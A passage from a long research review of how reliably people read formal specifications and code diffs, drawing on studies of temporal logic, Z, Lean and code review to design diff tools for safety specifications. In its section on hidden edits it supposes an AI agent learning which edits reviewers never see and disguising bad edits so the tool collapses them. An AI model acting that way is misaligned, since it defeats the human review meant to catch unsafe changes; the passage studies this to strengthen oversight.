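*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether making people work through examples would improve their judgement. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The specifications were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols.

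A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" without having to draw routes on the map first. The other participants had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For some of these participants, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
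|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people left after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points. It also lasted a single session, while much of the research favouring this kind of teaching covers a semester or more.

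The routes participants drew may explain why the exercise helped so little. A specification is invalid if it allows even one losing route, so drawing three winning routes doesn't show that it is valid. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than participants who answered correctly. So some people found winning routes that the specification allowed and wrongly concluded that it was valid, while others correctly called it invalid because of a losing route that it actually ruled out. In the group without software checks, 34% of all routes broke the specification.

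One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such edge cases and show them to people. A semantic diff does this for an edit when it produces a witness.

The evidence for the bias is mixed. Hurley and colleagues found no detectable difference in how accurately people judged valid and invalid specifications. But Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of temporal logic and found signs of the bias, with people less reliable at recognising when a sequence of events broke a formula than when it satisfied one. A team that relies on human approval should probably plan for the bias, because wrongly approving a bad specification usually does more harm than wrongly questioning a good one.

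### Misreading "always", "until" and "eventually"

The data for that reanalysis came from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied linear temporal logic, a widely used language for stating how a system should behave over time. The project began after two of the researchers watched a roboticist make a mistake while explaining the language in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the language, noticed the mistake.

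Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of questions over two years. They used the first, with 90 students, to learn which questions people found difficult. The later rounds involved 57 students on a university logic course, 29 researchers who had used the language before, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and vice versa, and judged whether a sequence of events, such as lights turning on and off, satisfied a formula.

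| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for reviewers. But the formulas were much smaller than a working specification, and even researchers who had used the language misread about one in seven of them.

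The commonest mistake in writing was to leave out "always". In reading, people more often added one that wasn't there. One question asked for the meaning of this formula:

```
Red => after(after(after(Red)))
```

Here "after" means "at the next moment". With no "always" in front, the formula means only that if the red light is on at the first moment, it is also on three moments later. Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students who thought aloud misread it as a rule for every moment. Each researcher answered only three of the five reading questions, so about 17 of them would have seen this one.

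This matters for diffs because an edit can delete only the word "always" from a specification. In the warehouse example, "safe" would then limit the robot's speed and load only at the first moment. Both line-based and tree-based diffs would mark the deletion, but a reviewer who mentally fills in the word might think the change harmless. A semantic diff could show an example of what the edited specification would allow, such as a robot that starts slowly and then speeds past someone.

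Students also had trouble with "until". In this language, "x until y" requires that y eventually happens. Half of the 57 students left this requirement out of at least one translation. Someone might write that a stopped robot stays still until a person resets it, meaning only that it mustn't move before then, but the formula also requires that a person eventually resets it.

A third mistake shows how a formula can look right and still let bad behaviour through. Participants had to write that the red light is on at exactly one moment, though not necessarily the first. Several answered:

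```
eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

Take a light that goes on, off, on, and then stays off. At the third moment it is on and never comes on again, so the formula is satisfied, although the light has been on twice. The formula only requires that there be a last moment when the light is on. A correct version also rules out earlier ones:

```
(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))
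```

Twelve of the 57 students and some of the researchers made this mistake, apparently because they took "eventually" to mean the first time the light comes on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A reviewer who shares an editor's misreading will think the faulty formula is correct.

### Two studies of Z, and why they disagree

Z is a notation for describing a system's data and operations with set theory and logic. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who knew Z to see whether they make the same logical mistakes that the general public makes in ordinary language. Most of the participants were academic staff, and the group averaged over four years' experience.

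They ran four experiments, including one on "if-then" rules. Participants read a rule and a fact and chose what followed, if anything. In one task, a nuclear reactor's status is "not OK" whenever the coolant is too hot, and the participant learns that the status is "not OK". Hot coolant may not be the only cause under this rule, so it would be a mistake, though a tempting one, to conclude that the coolant is too hot.

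The table restates the four kinds of inference using the warehouse robot's rule, "if a person is near, the robot is slow". Each percentage is an average over all the versions of that inference that Vinter and colleagues tested.

| Fact | What follows | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A person is near | The robot is slow | 98% |
| The robot is not slow | No person is near | 83% |
| No person is near | Nothing about its speed | 73% |
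| The robot is slow | Nothing about people | 85% |

People had the most trouble when the condition was false. A reviewer has to think through that case to see that edit 5 makes the speed rule vacuous.

On individual tasks, up to 45% of a group drew the same invalid conclusion. Vinter and colleagues point out that teams could easily overlook such errors in walk-throughs and peer review. A second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers are likely to make the same mistake.

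In this experiment, people who read about realistic systems answered correctly 90% of the time, compared with 79% for those who read about colours and shapes. But on many tasks in the other three experiments, people answered better with the abstract version. Meaningful names can remind readers what a rule is for, but can also lead them to rely on what they know about reactors instead of the formula itself.

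Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of a university course on Z and reported that modest training is enough for people to understand specifications. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols and 79% of those about if-then rules. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer wrote that Vinter's findings "do not necessarily hold", since most students understood if-then rules.

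The numbers hardly conflict, however, since Vinter's participants also scored 79% on abstract if-then rules. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer took this level as a sign that people understand formal specifications, while Vinter and colleagues concentrated on the remaining errors and how many people made the same ones. The students also had a different task. They worked out what a small specification does with given input, whereas Vinter's participants had to decide what follows from a rule, including when nothing does. The students had also been practising for about two months. Vinter's emphasis seems more useful for safety review, where one misread rule can undo a guarantee.

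Both groups found that performance depends on the kind of reasoning. The students' score fell from 83% on a single if-then rule to 66% when one rule was nested inside another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose descriptions don't cover everything. In most programming languages, a variable that a statement doesn't mention keeps its value. In Z, an operation that changes the system's state can leave an unmentioned variable free to take any value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs. Some of the students in the study of linear temporal logic made the same assumption when writing formulas.

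An editor could exploit programmers' habit of assuming that anything an operation's description doesn't mention stays the same. If the editor deletes "the speed limit stays the same" from the description, a programmer may see the deletion as tidying up, but in Z the operation could now change the limit to anything.

### An expert review with proofs as a cross-check

In the studies so far, researchers set the questions and knew the answers. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed specifications whose errors nobody knew in advance. AI models had written the specifications in Lean for 300 programming exercises, and every specification had passed automated tests and checks by AI judges.

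Each specification states which inputs are valid and defines a correct output twice, once in a form suited to proofs and once in a form that a computer can run on test cases. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared every specification without help from AI against the plain-language exercise. Separately, AI agents tried to prove that the two definitions agree on all valid inputs. These attempts can reveal an input on which the definitions disagree.

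The reviewer and the proof attempts found 14 specification errors in total. The reviewer alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three. In the nine that only the reviewer found, both descriptions contained the same misunderstanding, so the agents had proved that the descriptions agreed. Like ProofPatch's automatic checks, a proof attempt can't detect a wrong requirement that is stated consistently.

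One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was in a clause of this form:

for every i, i < n → A ↔ B

The intended meaning was that, for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean groups the symbols differently:

for every i, (i < n → A) ↔ B

When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the clause requires B to hold there too. The resulting specification rejected every output, yet Wang and colleagues note that its text "reads correctly". A syntax tree, or a display that adds the implied brackets, would have shown the problem. An edit that inserts the missing brackets would look stylistic but would change what the specification means.

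The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors, or 86%, but this probably overstates how thorough the review was, because the total leaves out any errors that both the review and the proof attempts missed. The five errors that the proof attempts exposed are a better test. The reviewer caught three of them, though five is far too few for a reliable estimate.

In a second exercise, two reviewers examined 100 specifications that the researchers' own trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They found ten errors, each a missing restriction on the input, such as the range of values it may take. Both reviewers examined 20 of the specifications and agreed on all of them, finding the same two errors. Random tests had missed these errors because such tests rarely produce inputs at the edge of what is allowed.

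These reviewers look much more capable than the people judging capture-the-flag plans, plausibly because they were experts, had a plain-language description to compare with the formal text, and worked through a list of questions about each part. Their work wasn't a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show which of these helped. Anyone planning a review of safety specifications could provide the description and the questions fairly easily, but expertise would be harder to supply.

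### Plain language, better notation and examples

There is little evidence that translating formulas into plain language helps people read them. The English format in the capture-the-flag experiment made no detectable difference. Hurley and colleagues left out translations, citing earlier work by Vinter and Loomes in which people reading plain-language versions reverted to everyday habits of reasoning.

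English words can also mislead in a formal language. Some students wrote "Red after (not Red)" to say that one thing follows another, as they might in an English sentence. In the language they were using, "after" applied only to the expression that came next, and the space before it meant "and", so the formula produced no error but had a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues changed the word to "next_state" for a later round, which appears from their data to have helped. They also persuaded the maintainers of the modelling language Alloy to stop treating such spaces as "and".

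Teaching could target the known mistakes. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor that does this and adapts its exercises to each learner's weaknesses.

Another approach doesn't require people to work with formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a system for users who know how something should behave but can't write temporal logic. It shows them example sequences of events, asks which are acceptable, and discards every candidate formula that conflicts with an answer.

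The study of linear temporal logic offers some support for this. When the 57 students judged whether a given sequence satisfied a formula, Greenman and colleagues traced 64 of 513 answers, about 12%, to a misconception. The students got 23% of their translations into English wrong. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess. A witness from a semantic diff requires even less of the reader, since the tool has already worked out which version allows it.

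### Whole specifications and edits

Participants in these studies read each specification or formula on its own, without comparing an old version with a new one, so the results can't show whether one kind of diff works better than another. They show how well people read formal specifications, which affects their review of any diff, in addition to the limits on attention that affect all code review.

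Showing reviewers two versions of a specification could make their reviews better or worse. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, rather than whether one is, so that they can't simply say yes. A diff already puts two versions side by side, and a reviewer who has to say which is safer may think harder than one who is asked to approve the new version. But a reviewer may also trust whatever the diff leaves unmarked, including a definition that the edit has made vacuous. Half the specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment were invalid, so its participants had less reason to expect a good one than a reviewer who has just approved fifty good edits in a row.

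## Controlled experiments on what code reviewers miss

Five experiments published between 2019 and 2022 used ordinary Java code with planted errors, so they test attention more than skill with formal logic. But unlike the experiments on formal specifications, they had people review a change in a tool much like the ones programmers use at work.

### The first file and the last

GitHub and most other review tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and reviewers tend to read them in that order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of moves between files were to the next one in the list.

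Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether this order affects what people find. They wrote a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one error in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. For about half the participants, they swapped the two files, renaming them so that the list stayed alphabetical. They didn't tell participants about the errors or the purpose of the experiment. Of the 372 people who opened it, 106 finished and made a serious attempt, and 72 of those were software developers.

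The two errors were quite different:

- **Corner case.** The documentation gives customers at membership levels 2 to 4 a 10% discount, but the code gives it only to levels 3 and 4.
- **Missing break.** The code sets shipping costs country by country. The entry for the UK lacks the "break" command that should end it, so the program runs on into the next entry and doubles the cost.

| Error | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
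|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case error were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities, but they compare the people who found the error with the people who missed it:

odds = number who found it ÷ number who missed it

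probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The odds of finding the error were 34 ÷ 22, or 1.55, when the file came first and 18 ÷ 32, or 0.56, when it came last, which is 64% lower. The probability of finding it fell by 25 percentage points, or about two fifths, from 34 ÷ 56 = 61% to 18 ÷ 50 = 36%.

The same cut in odds lowers the chance of finding an error proportionally more when the error is harder to find. If 90% of reviewers would find an error in the first file, the odds are 9 to 1. Cutting them by 64% leaves about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. For an error that 20% would find in the first file, the chance falls to about 8%.

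The size of the effect is also quite uncertain. Fregnan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for experience, interruptions and time spent. Based on their reported standard error, the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 83%.

For the missing break, the difference between 52% and 43% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is not good evidence that position mattered, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the missing break takes less mental effort to find because a reviewer can recognise the pattern without understanding the code. One participant always checks for missing breaks because they have left them out before. To find the corner-case error, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two don't match.

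Most bad edits to a specification are probably more like the corner case, because "distance to a person < 1 m" does not look wrong on its own.

Although file position affected the participants, 73% said afterwards that it had made no difference to whether they found the corner-case error. They had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. A team that asks its reviewers whether file order matters may well get the wrong answer.

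### Comments on 219,476 pull requests

Before the experiment, Fregnan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real reviews. They collected 219,476 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for review before merging) from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 had received any review comments from people. The researchers focused on pull requests with two to ten files, and counted only the first comment in each discussion so that long discussions wouldn't distort the totals.

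Files near the top of the list received more comments. The correlation between position and number of comments was weak, at −0.20, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that later files always receive fewer. It weakened to −0.15 when the researchers looked only at the first version of each change and its comments.

Files lower in the list might get fewer comments for reasons other than their position. Test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments. Fregnan and colleagues therefore built a model that controlled for this, as well as for the number of lines added and deleted and the number of people commenting. They still estimated that moving a file from the top of the list to the bottom lowers the odds that it gets any comment by up to about 29%.

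Later files may have received fewer comments because they contained fewer errors, or because a reviewer pointed out a repeated problem once and left the author to fix the rest. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests by hand and found reviewers doing the latter in eight. The experiment addresses this uncertainty by showing that a file's position can cause reviewers to miss errors, while the pull requests show that the pattern also occurs in everyday work. Both involve only Java.

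Alphabetical order could be particularly bad for safety specifications. If a project keeps its specification in a file called "safety" and its world model in one called "world", edits to the world model will appear near the end of the list. Edit 5 in the warehouse example, which makes the speed rule vacuous with one plausible-looking assumption, would be there. Fregnan and colleagues propose showing the most critical files first. A tool with a semantic diff could do this by listing edits that weaken the specification first, then those it can't classify, then cosmetic ones. The best order is still an open question, which *Does Order Matter?* (2026) and *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) have since taken up.

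### Errors that span two places

Delocalised defects are errors that a reviewer can't detect by looking at only one part of a change. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied them in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, using changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers. In one example, a function and the code that calls it each look fine alone, but the function expects a column's old position followed by its new position, and the calling code supplies the new position first.

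Fifty people, nearly all of them professional developers, each reviewed three code changes. The first displayed 31 lines and contained three errors. The other two came in random order, one with 490 lines and nine errors and the other with 233 lines and ten errors. Afterwards, 45 participants took a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They had to remember a series of letters while solving an arithmetic problem after each one.

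People with better working memory found more of the delocalised defects. The correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. For all other errors it was almost exactly zero. Baum and colleagues note that a high memory score seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalised defects but didn't guarantee it. Time spent reviewing correlated more strongly with the number of delocalised defects found, at 0.44. The researchers couldn't assign working memory at random, so the study can't show that it caused the difference, although the contrast between the two kinds of error makes that more plausible.

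In the 490-line change, participants found about 35% of both the delocalised defects and the others. In the 233-line change, which had more complicated logic, they found 21% of the delocalised defects and 41% of the others.

Baum and colleagues also planted the same kind of error, a swapped pair of inputs, in a small change and a large one. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found it. The large change contained two such errors; 19 of the same participants (38%) found one of them, and 16 (32%) found the other.

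The small change always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain much, because people did about equally badly whether the large change came second or third. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large change overloaded people or whether they chose to put less effort into each part of it. One obvious remedy is to split large changes, which di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested experimentally in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

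Reviewers face the same difficulty when someone edits a definition that is far from the rule that uses it, as would happen with edit 4 if "near" and "safe" were in different files. Their task is then harder than that of Baum's participants, because the diff of edit 4 leaves out "safe", whereas the participants' change included both mismatched pieces of code.

A tool might therefore help by showing the edited definition next to every rule that depends on it, so that the reviewer has less to remember. Tools such as ProofPatch and Lean Atlas already compute these dependencies. None of these experiments tested such a display, and the closest evidence is inconclusive. Baum and colleagues theorised that reviewers work best when related parts of a change are together and information comes before they need it. They compared the best and worst orders under this theory, considering only orders that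 kept each file whole. The 18 people who tried both found a median of 8.7 errors an hour with the best order and 5.5 with the worst, a difference that could be due to chance. When the orders could mix parts of different files, the median favoured the theory but the average went slightly against it.

### Asking people to look for security flaws

The simplest way to direct reviewers' attention is to tell them what to look for. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long been able to break.

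The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two received the second group's instructions plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions, all relevant to this change. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

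| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Also given the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Also given the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. The checklists added little or nothing to this effect. Braz and colleagues write that people who received the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is again a ratio of odds.

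So most people who missed the flaws without the instruction could probably have found at least one of them. Several said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code. One assumed that someone else would assess security separately. Others didn't know that MD5 was weak, so neither the instruction nor the checklist could help them much. One participant who had the checklist still judged MD5 to be a good choice.

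Projects could similarly ask specification reviewers to look for edits that make it easier for a system to pass verification. This takes almost no effort, and the result suggests that it could help a great deal. But the experiment may overstate the practical benefit. The researchers had removed every other known problem from the code, so they couldn't measure whether people who concentrated on security missed more errors of other kinds. The instruction was also new to the participants. In a real project it would presumably appear on every review, and people may stop noticing it.

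### Comments that other reviewers have left

In most code review tools, reviewers can read each other's comments as soon as someone posts them. After reading about one kind of error, they may look for more of the same and overlook other kinds. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this on 85 developers.

Each developer reviewed one of two changes, each of which contained two errors of the same kind and one of a different kind. Some developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar errors. Spadini and colleagues then counted how many developers found the other similar error and how many found the different one.

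In the first change, the matching errors were failures to check whether an input was null, meaning it had no value. Using a null value can crash a Java program, but reviewers seldom look for missing checks because they expect the rest of the program to have checked already. In the second change, the matching errors were in corner cases, which reviewers normally look for.

| Error still to find | With the comment | Without the comment |
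|---|---|---|
| Change 1: a second unchecked input | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: a corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2: a second corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: a different null error | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment reminds people of errors they would not otherwise think of, without distracting them from others. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less certain. In both changes, people who had read the comment found the unrelated error somewhat less often, and groups of about twenty are too small to rule out a real distraction. For the corner case in the first change, the results are compatible with anything from a large drop in the odds of finding it to a doubling.

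Another experiment by Spadini and others, which the same paper summarises, is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Reviewers who read the test code first found more errors in the tests than other reviewers did and just as many in the main program, but they raised fewer points about the program's maintainability.

The result for unchecked inputs is encouraging for tools that report unusual problems. Few reviewers are likely to ask whether an edit has made a rule vacuous. If a tool comments on one vacuous rule, reviewers may start to check for others, including some the tool can't detect, such as a rule whose condition is possible in the world model but almost never arises in reality. This is a guess, because the comments in the experiment appeared to come from people, and reviewers may treat automatic messages differently.

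### Checklists and step-by-step guidance

Braz and colleagues gave the security instruction to everyone who had a checklist, so they couldn't measure the effect of a checklist alone. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups who reviewed the same jEdit changes that Baum and colleagues had used. One group had no guidance, and another had a checklist of 18 items. The third had the same items in a tool that led them through the change one class and one method at a time, highlighted the relevant code, and made them mark each item before going on. For every planted error, the checklist had at least one relevant item that didn't give the answer away.

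The researchers hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed results from 67. Most had little or no experience of code review, and they found only about 8% of the errors.

| Average share of errors found | No guidance | Checklist | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| 490-line change | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 233-line change | 1% | 4% | 2% |
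| Average time for all three | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

A few of these differences are statistically significant in some of the analyses. The step-by-step guidance appeared to help with the small change, and the checklist with the 233-line one. But the small change had only three errors and most people found none, so a few successful participants could account for the pattern. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues say they can't conclude that guidance and performance are strongly related.

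In the earlier experiment, Baum's participants reviewed the same changes without any checklist and found 59% of the errors in the small one and 35% of those in the large ones. Part of the gap between the two experiments is due to who took part. Baum's participants were volunteers, most of them reviewed code at least once a week, and the good performers could win a cash prize. Another 42 people dropped out after submitting the first review, on which they had done worse than those who stayed. Even so, the difference between the two groups was far larger than the effect of any checklist in either study.

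The expert reviewers of AI-written Lean specifications also had a list of questions, which may have worked mainly by helping them apply what they knew. A checklist can remind a reviewer to ask whether an assumption in the world model is realistic, but the reviewer needs to know something about warehouses to answer.

### When bad edits are rare

Baum and colleagues planted or left nine or ten errors in each large change that participants reviewed. One participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". The researchers acknowledge that working programmers see far fewer errors per change, and recommend studying whether the difference affects the results.

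Psychologists have studied a similar question in visual search tasks, such as checking luggage scans for weapons. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "no".

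If specification reviewers behave the same way, a diff tool that hides cosmetic edits would save them time and help them catch more bad edits. Suppose a project receives 1,000 edits, of which 900 are cosmetic and 10 are bad. Without the tool, 1% of the edits a reviewer sees are bad. If the tool reliably hides the cosmetic edits, the reviewer sees only the other 100, including all 10 bad ones, so the rate rises to 10%. At the laboratory miss rates, the reviewer would miss three bad edits without the tool and one or two with it.

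Applying these rates to review is an inference, and the exact numbers are unreliable there. A volunteer in a visual search looks at a picture for a second or two and presses a key, while a reviewer may spend several minutes working out what an edit does. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses were hasty key presses, which volunteers fixed when they could correct their last answer. Reviewers can usually withdraw a hasty approval before anyone merges the change, so that part of the effect may not carry over to review. The tendency to stop looking early seems more likely to carry over, especially when a reviewer has dozens of edits to check.

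AI agents could make the problem worse. In all five code review experiments, people wrote the changes and chose which errors to plant. An agent can propose far more edits than a human team, and if nearly all of them are sound, the bad ones become even rarer. Its mistakes may also look different from the ones reviewers have learned to expect.

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the misses. Most failed, but people missed fewer targets when the search was interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. A project might help its reviewers in the same way by occasionally giving them a batch of practice edits, many of them bad, and telling them straight away which bad ones they had missed. It would have to keep the practice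 edits out of the real specification, but it would also learn which kinds of bad edit its reviewers tend to approve.

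## User studies of other ways to show a change

Some researchers have changed the display itself instead of giving reviewers instructions, checklists or practice edits. They have split a change into parts, marked harmless edits, drawn a map of the program or shown examples of what a rule allows. Most timed people or asked what they thought of the display, and only a few counted mistakes. The studies below use program code, spreadsheets or a single version of a specification, and none compares line-based, tree-based and semantic diffs of the same edits to a formal specification.

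### Splitting a mixed change

Pull requests often mix edits made for different reasons. To find out whether splitting such pull requests helps, di Biase and colleagues asked 28 people (12 professional developers and 16 master's or PhD students) to review changes to an arcade game of about 3,000 lines. Everyone first added three features to the game to learn the code. Half then reviewed one pull request that combined a refactoring with a new feature, and the other half reviewed the same edits as two pull requests.

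People who reviewed the split version found no more defects and understood the purpose of the change no better, but they raised fewer false alarms and looked up more of the surrounding code. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in the number of defects found.

Di Biase and colleagues ran the experiment partly to check earlier work by Tao and Kim (2015), whose student participants did better on review tasks with split changes and took about as long as with unsplit ones. Tao and Kim's participants reviewed changes split by an automatic tool, whereas di Biase and colleagues split the change themselves.

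Splitting may also help reviewers of specifications in a way that neither experiment measured. In the earlier example, an editor renames "near" to "close" and changes 2 m to 1 m in one proposal. That proposal is a consequential edit, so a reviewer has to read all of it. If the editor proposes the rename separately, a semantic diff can confirm that it doesn't change the meaning, and the reviewer only has to think about the new distance.

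Someone still has to split the changes. *D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) presents an editor for moving edits between two consecutive commits. It shows three versions of a file side by side: before the first commit, between the two commits, and after the second. The user moves an edit from one commit to the other by changing the middle version.

Muto and colleagues took eight pairs of well-separated commits and moved about a fifth of the changed lines into the wrong commit. Eight computer science students then tried to put the lines back, using D-Diff for four pairs and a popular code editor for the other four. The median time was 230 seconds with D-Diff and 530 with the editor, but D-Diff's effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. The time saving may be smaller in ordinary work, because most of the planted errors were misplaced lines, and D-Diff has buttons for moving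 lines.

Participants did worst when one line contained edits that belonged to different commits, and some didn't notice that the edits were separate. In one task, they could have noticed only if they knew a default setting in an outside library. The warehouse example has the same problem, because the new name and the new distance are both on the line that defines "near". Someone who splits the proposal line by line would put both edits in the part labelled "rename".

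### Marking cosmetic edits

A tool can also keep the change in one piece and mark the parts that only reorganise the code. *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) describes a browser extension that does this on GitHub. When a programmer moves a function, RAID puts a button beside the deleted lines and another beside the added ones. Clicking either button opens a window that shows the old and new versions of the function side by side and marks only the lines that differ.

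Eight professional developers at a company that makes music software used RAID for three months. They created 325 pull requests, of which 84 contained refactorings. For moved functions and data structures, the median number of lines marked as changed fell from 14.5 in GitHub's diff to 2 in RAID's window. When a programmer had turned part of one function into a new function, the median fell from 113 to 55. All eight developers said RAID improved on the ordinary diff.

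Brito and Valente use the number of marked lines to estimate mental effort, and acknowledge that it doesn't measure how much effort people saved. They didn't count how many errors reviewers found with or without RAID. A reviewer who reads 2 lines instead of 14.5 probably finishes sooner, but those are the right 2 lines only if the tool has matched the functions correctly. When Brito and Valente checked the moves and extractions RAID reported by hand, 10 (13.2%) were not real.

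An earlier tool, ReviewFactor, separates refactorings from other edits, and reviewers read the refactorings last. Ge and colleagues, who built it, had surveyed 35 developers, 33 of whom said refactorings can slow down the review of other changes. Brito and Valente point out that it is unclear how ReviewFactor handles a refactored function that also contains another edit. The research on tree-based diffs found that programmers often mix the two.

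### When a tool hides the wrong edit

If a tool labels a consequential edit as cosmetic and hides it, the reviewer has no chance of catching it. The earlier example of 1,000 edits, with 900 cosmetic and 10 bad, can give a rough idea of how many such mistakes a project could afford. At the miss rates from the visual search experiments, a reviewer who sees all 1,000 edits catches 7 of the 10 bad ones. If the tool hides the 900 cosmetic edits and also a share h of the bad ones, the reviewer catches about

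10 × (1 − h) × 0.84

This is 8.4 if the tool hides no bad edits and 7 if it hides one sixth of them, which is the break-even point. A tool that hides two of the ten would therefore do slightly more harm than good. The miss rates come from a very different task, so the true break-even point could be well above or below one sixth.

RAID's error rate is the share of the tool's labels that were wrong, whereas h is the share of bad edits that the tool labels as cosmetic, so the error rate can't simply replace h. An AI agent that learns which edits reviewers never see could also raise h by writing its bad edits in a form that the tool hides.

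A diff tool can collapse cosmetic edits under a short label that reviewers can open, instead of removing them. But reviewers may not open it. RAID's users clicked 60% of the buttons for moved data structures, 29% of those for moved functions, and 13% of those for changes to a function's signature, such as its list of inputs. These users could see the same code in the ordinary diff, so they had less reason to click than reviewers whose tool had collapsed it. Even so, a project shouldn't assume that reviewers will open most collapsed edits.

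A diff tool would be safer if it collapsed an edit only when a solver or proof checker had confirmed that the two versions are equivalent. The label on a collapsed edit should also show any changed names. A reviewer who reads "near renamed to touching in 200 places" can then object to the misleading new name without opening all 200.

Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes collapsing much more of the diff. AI agents would write the code and the proofs, and reviewers would see only changes to the specifications of public interfaces and to shared type definitions. In an illustrative example, the reviewer reads a 15-line specification diff while 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof stay collapsed.

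Before a person opens the change, software checks it for unproved assumptions and for conditions that can never arise. Another AI agent writes test cases from the original plain-language request and proves that the specification implies them. If the request was for the warehouse robot to be slow within 2 m of people, a test at 1.5 m would expose edit 4, because the edited specification no longer requires the robot to be slow there.

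Hickey's paper is a proposal and has no data from reviewers. Hickey estimates a reduction in reading of more than 90%, but the first planned test of that estimate will only count lines. In a planned experiment on readability, software engineers and AI models will answer questions about five specifications, each written in two formal languages and in ordinary mathematical notation. The questions are about whole specifications, so the experiment won't test whether people notice edits.

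Collapsing proofs is reasonable, since a proof checker verifies them, but collapsing definitions is riskier. If an interface rule uses "near" and the tool treats the definition of "near" as an internal detail, it would hide edit 4. To avoid this, the tool would have to keep everything the rule depends on, directly or indirectly, expanded.

### Blocks of text and syntax trees

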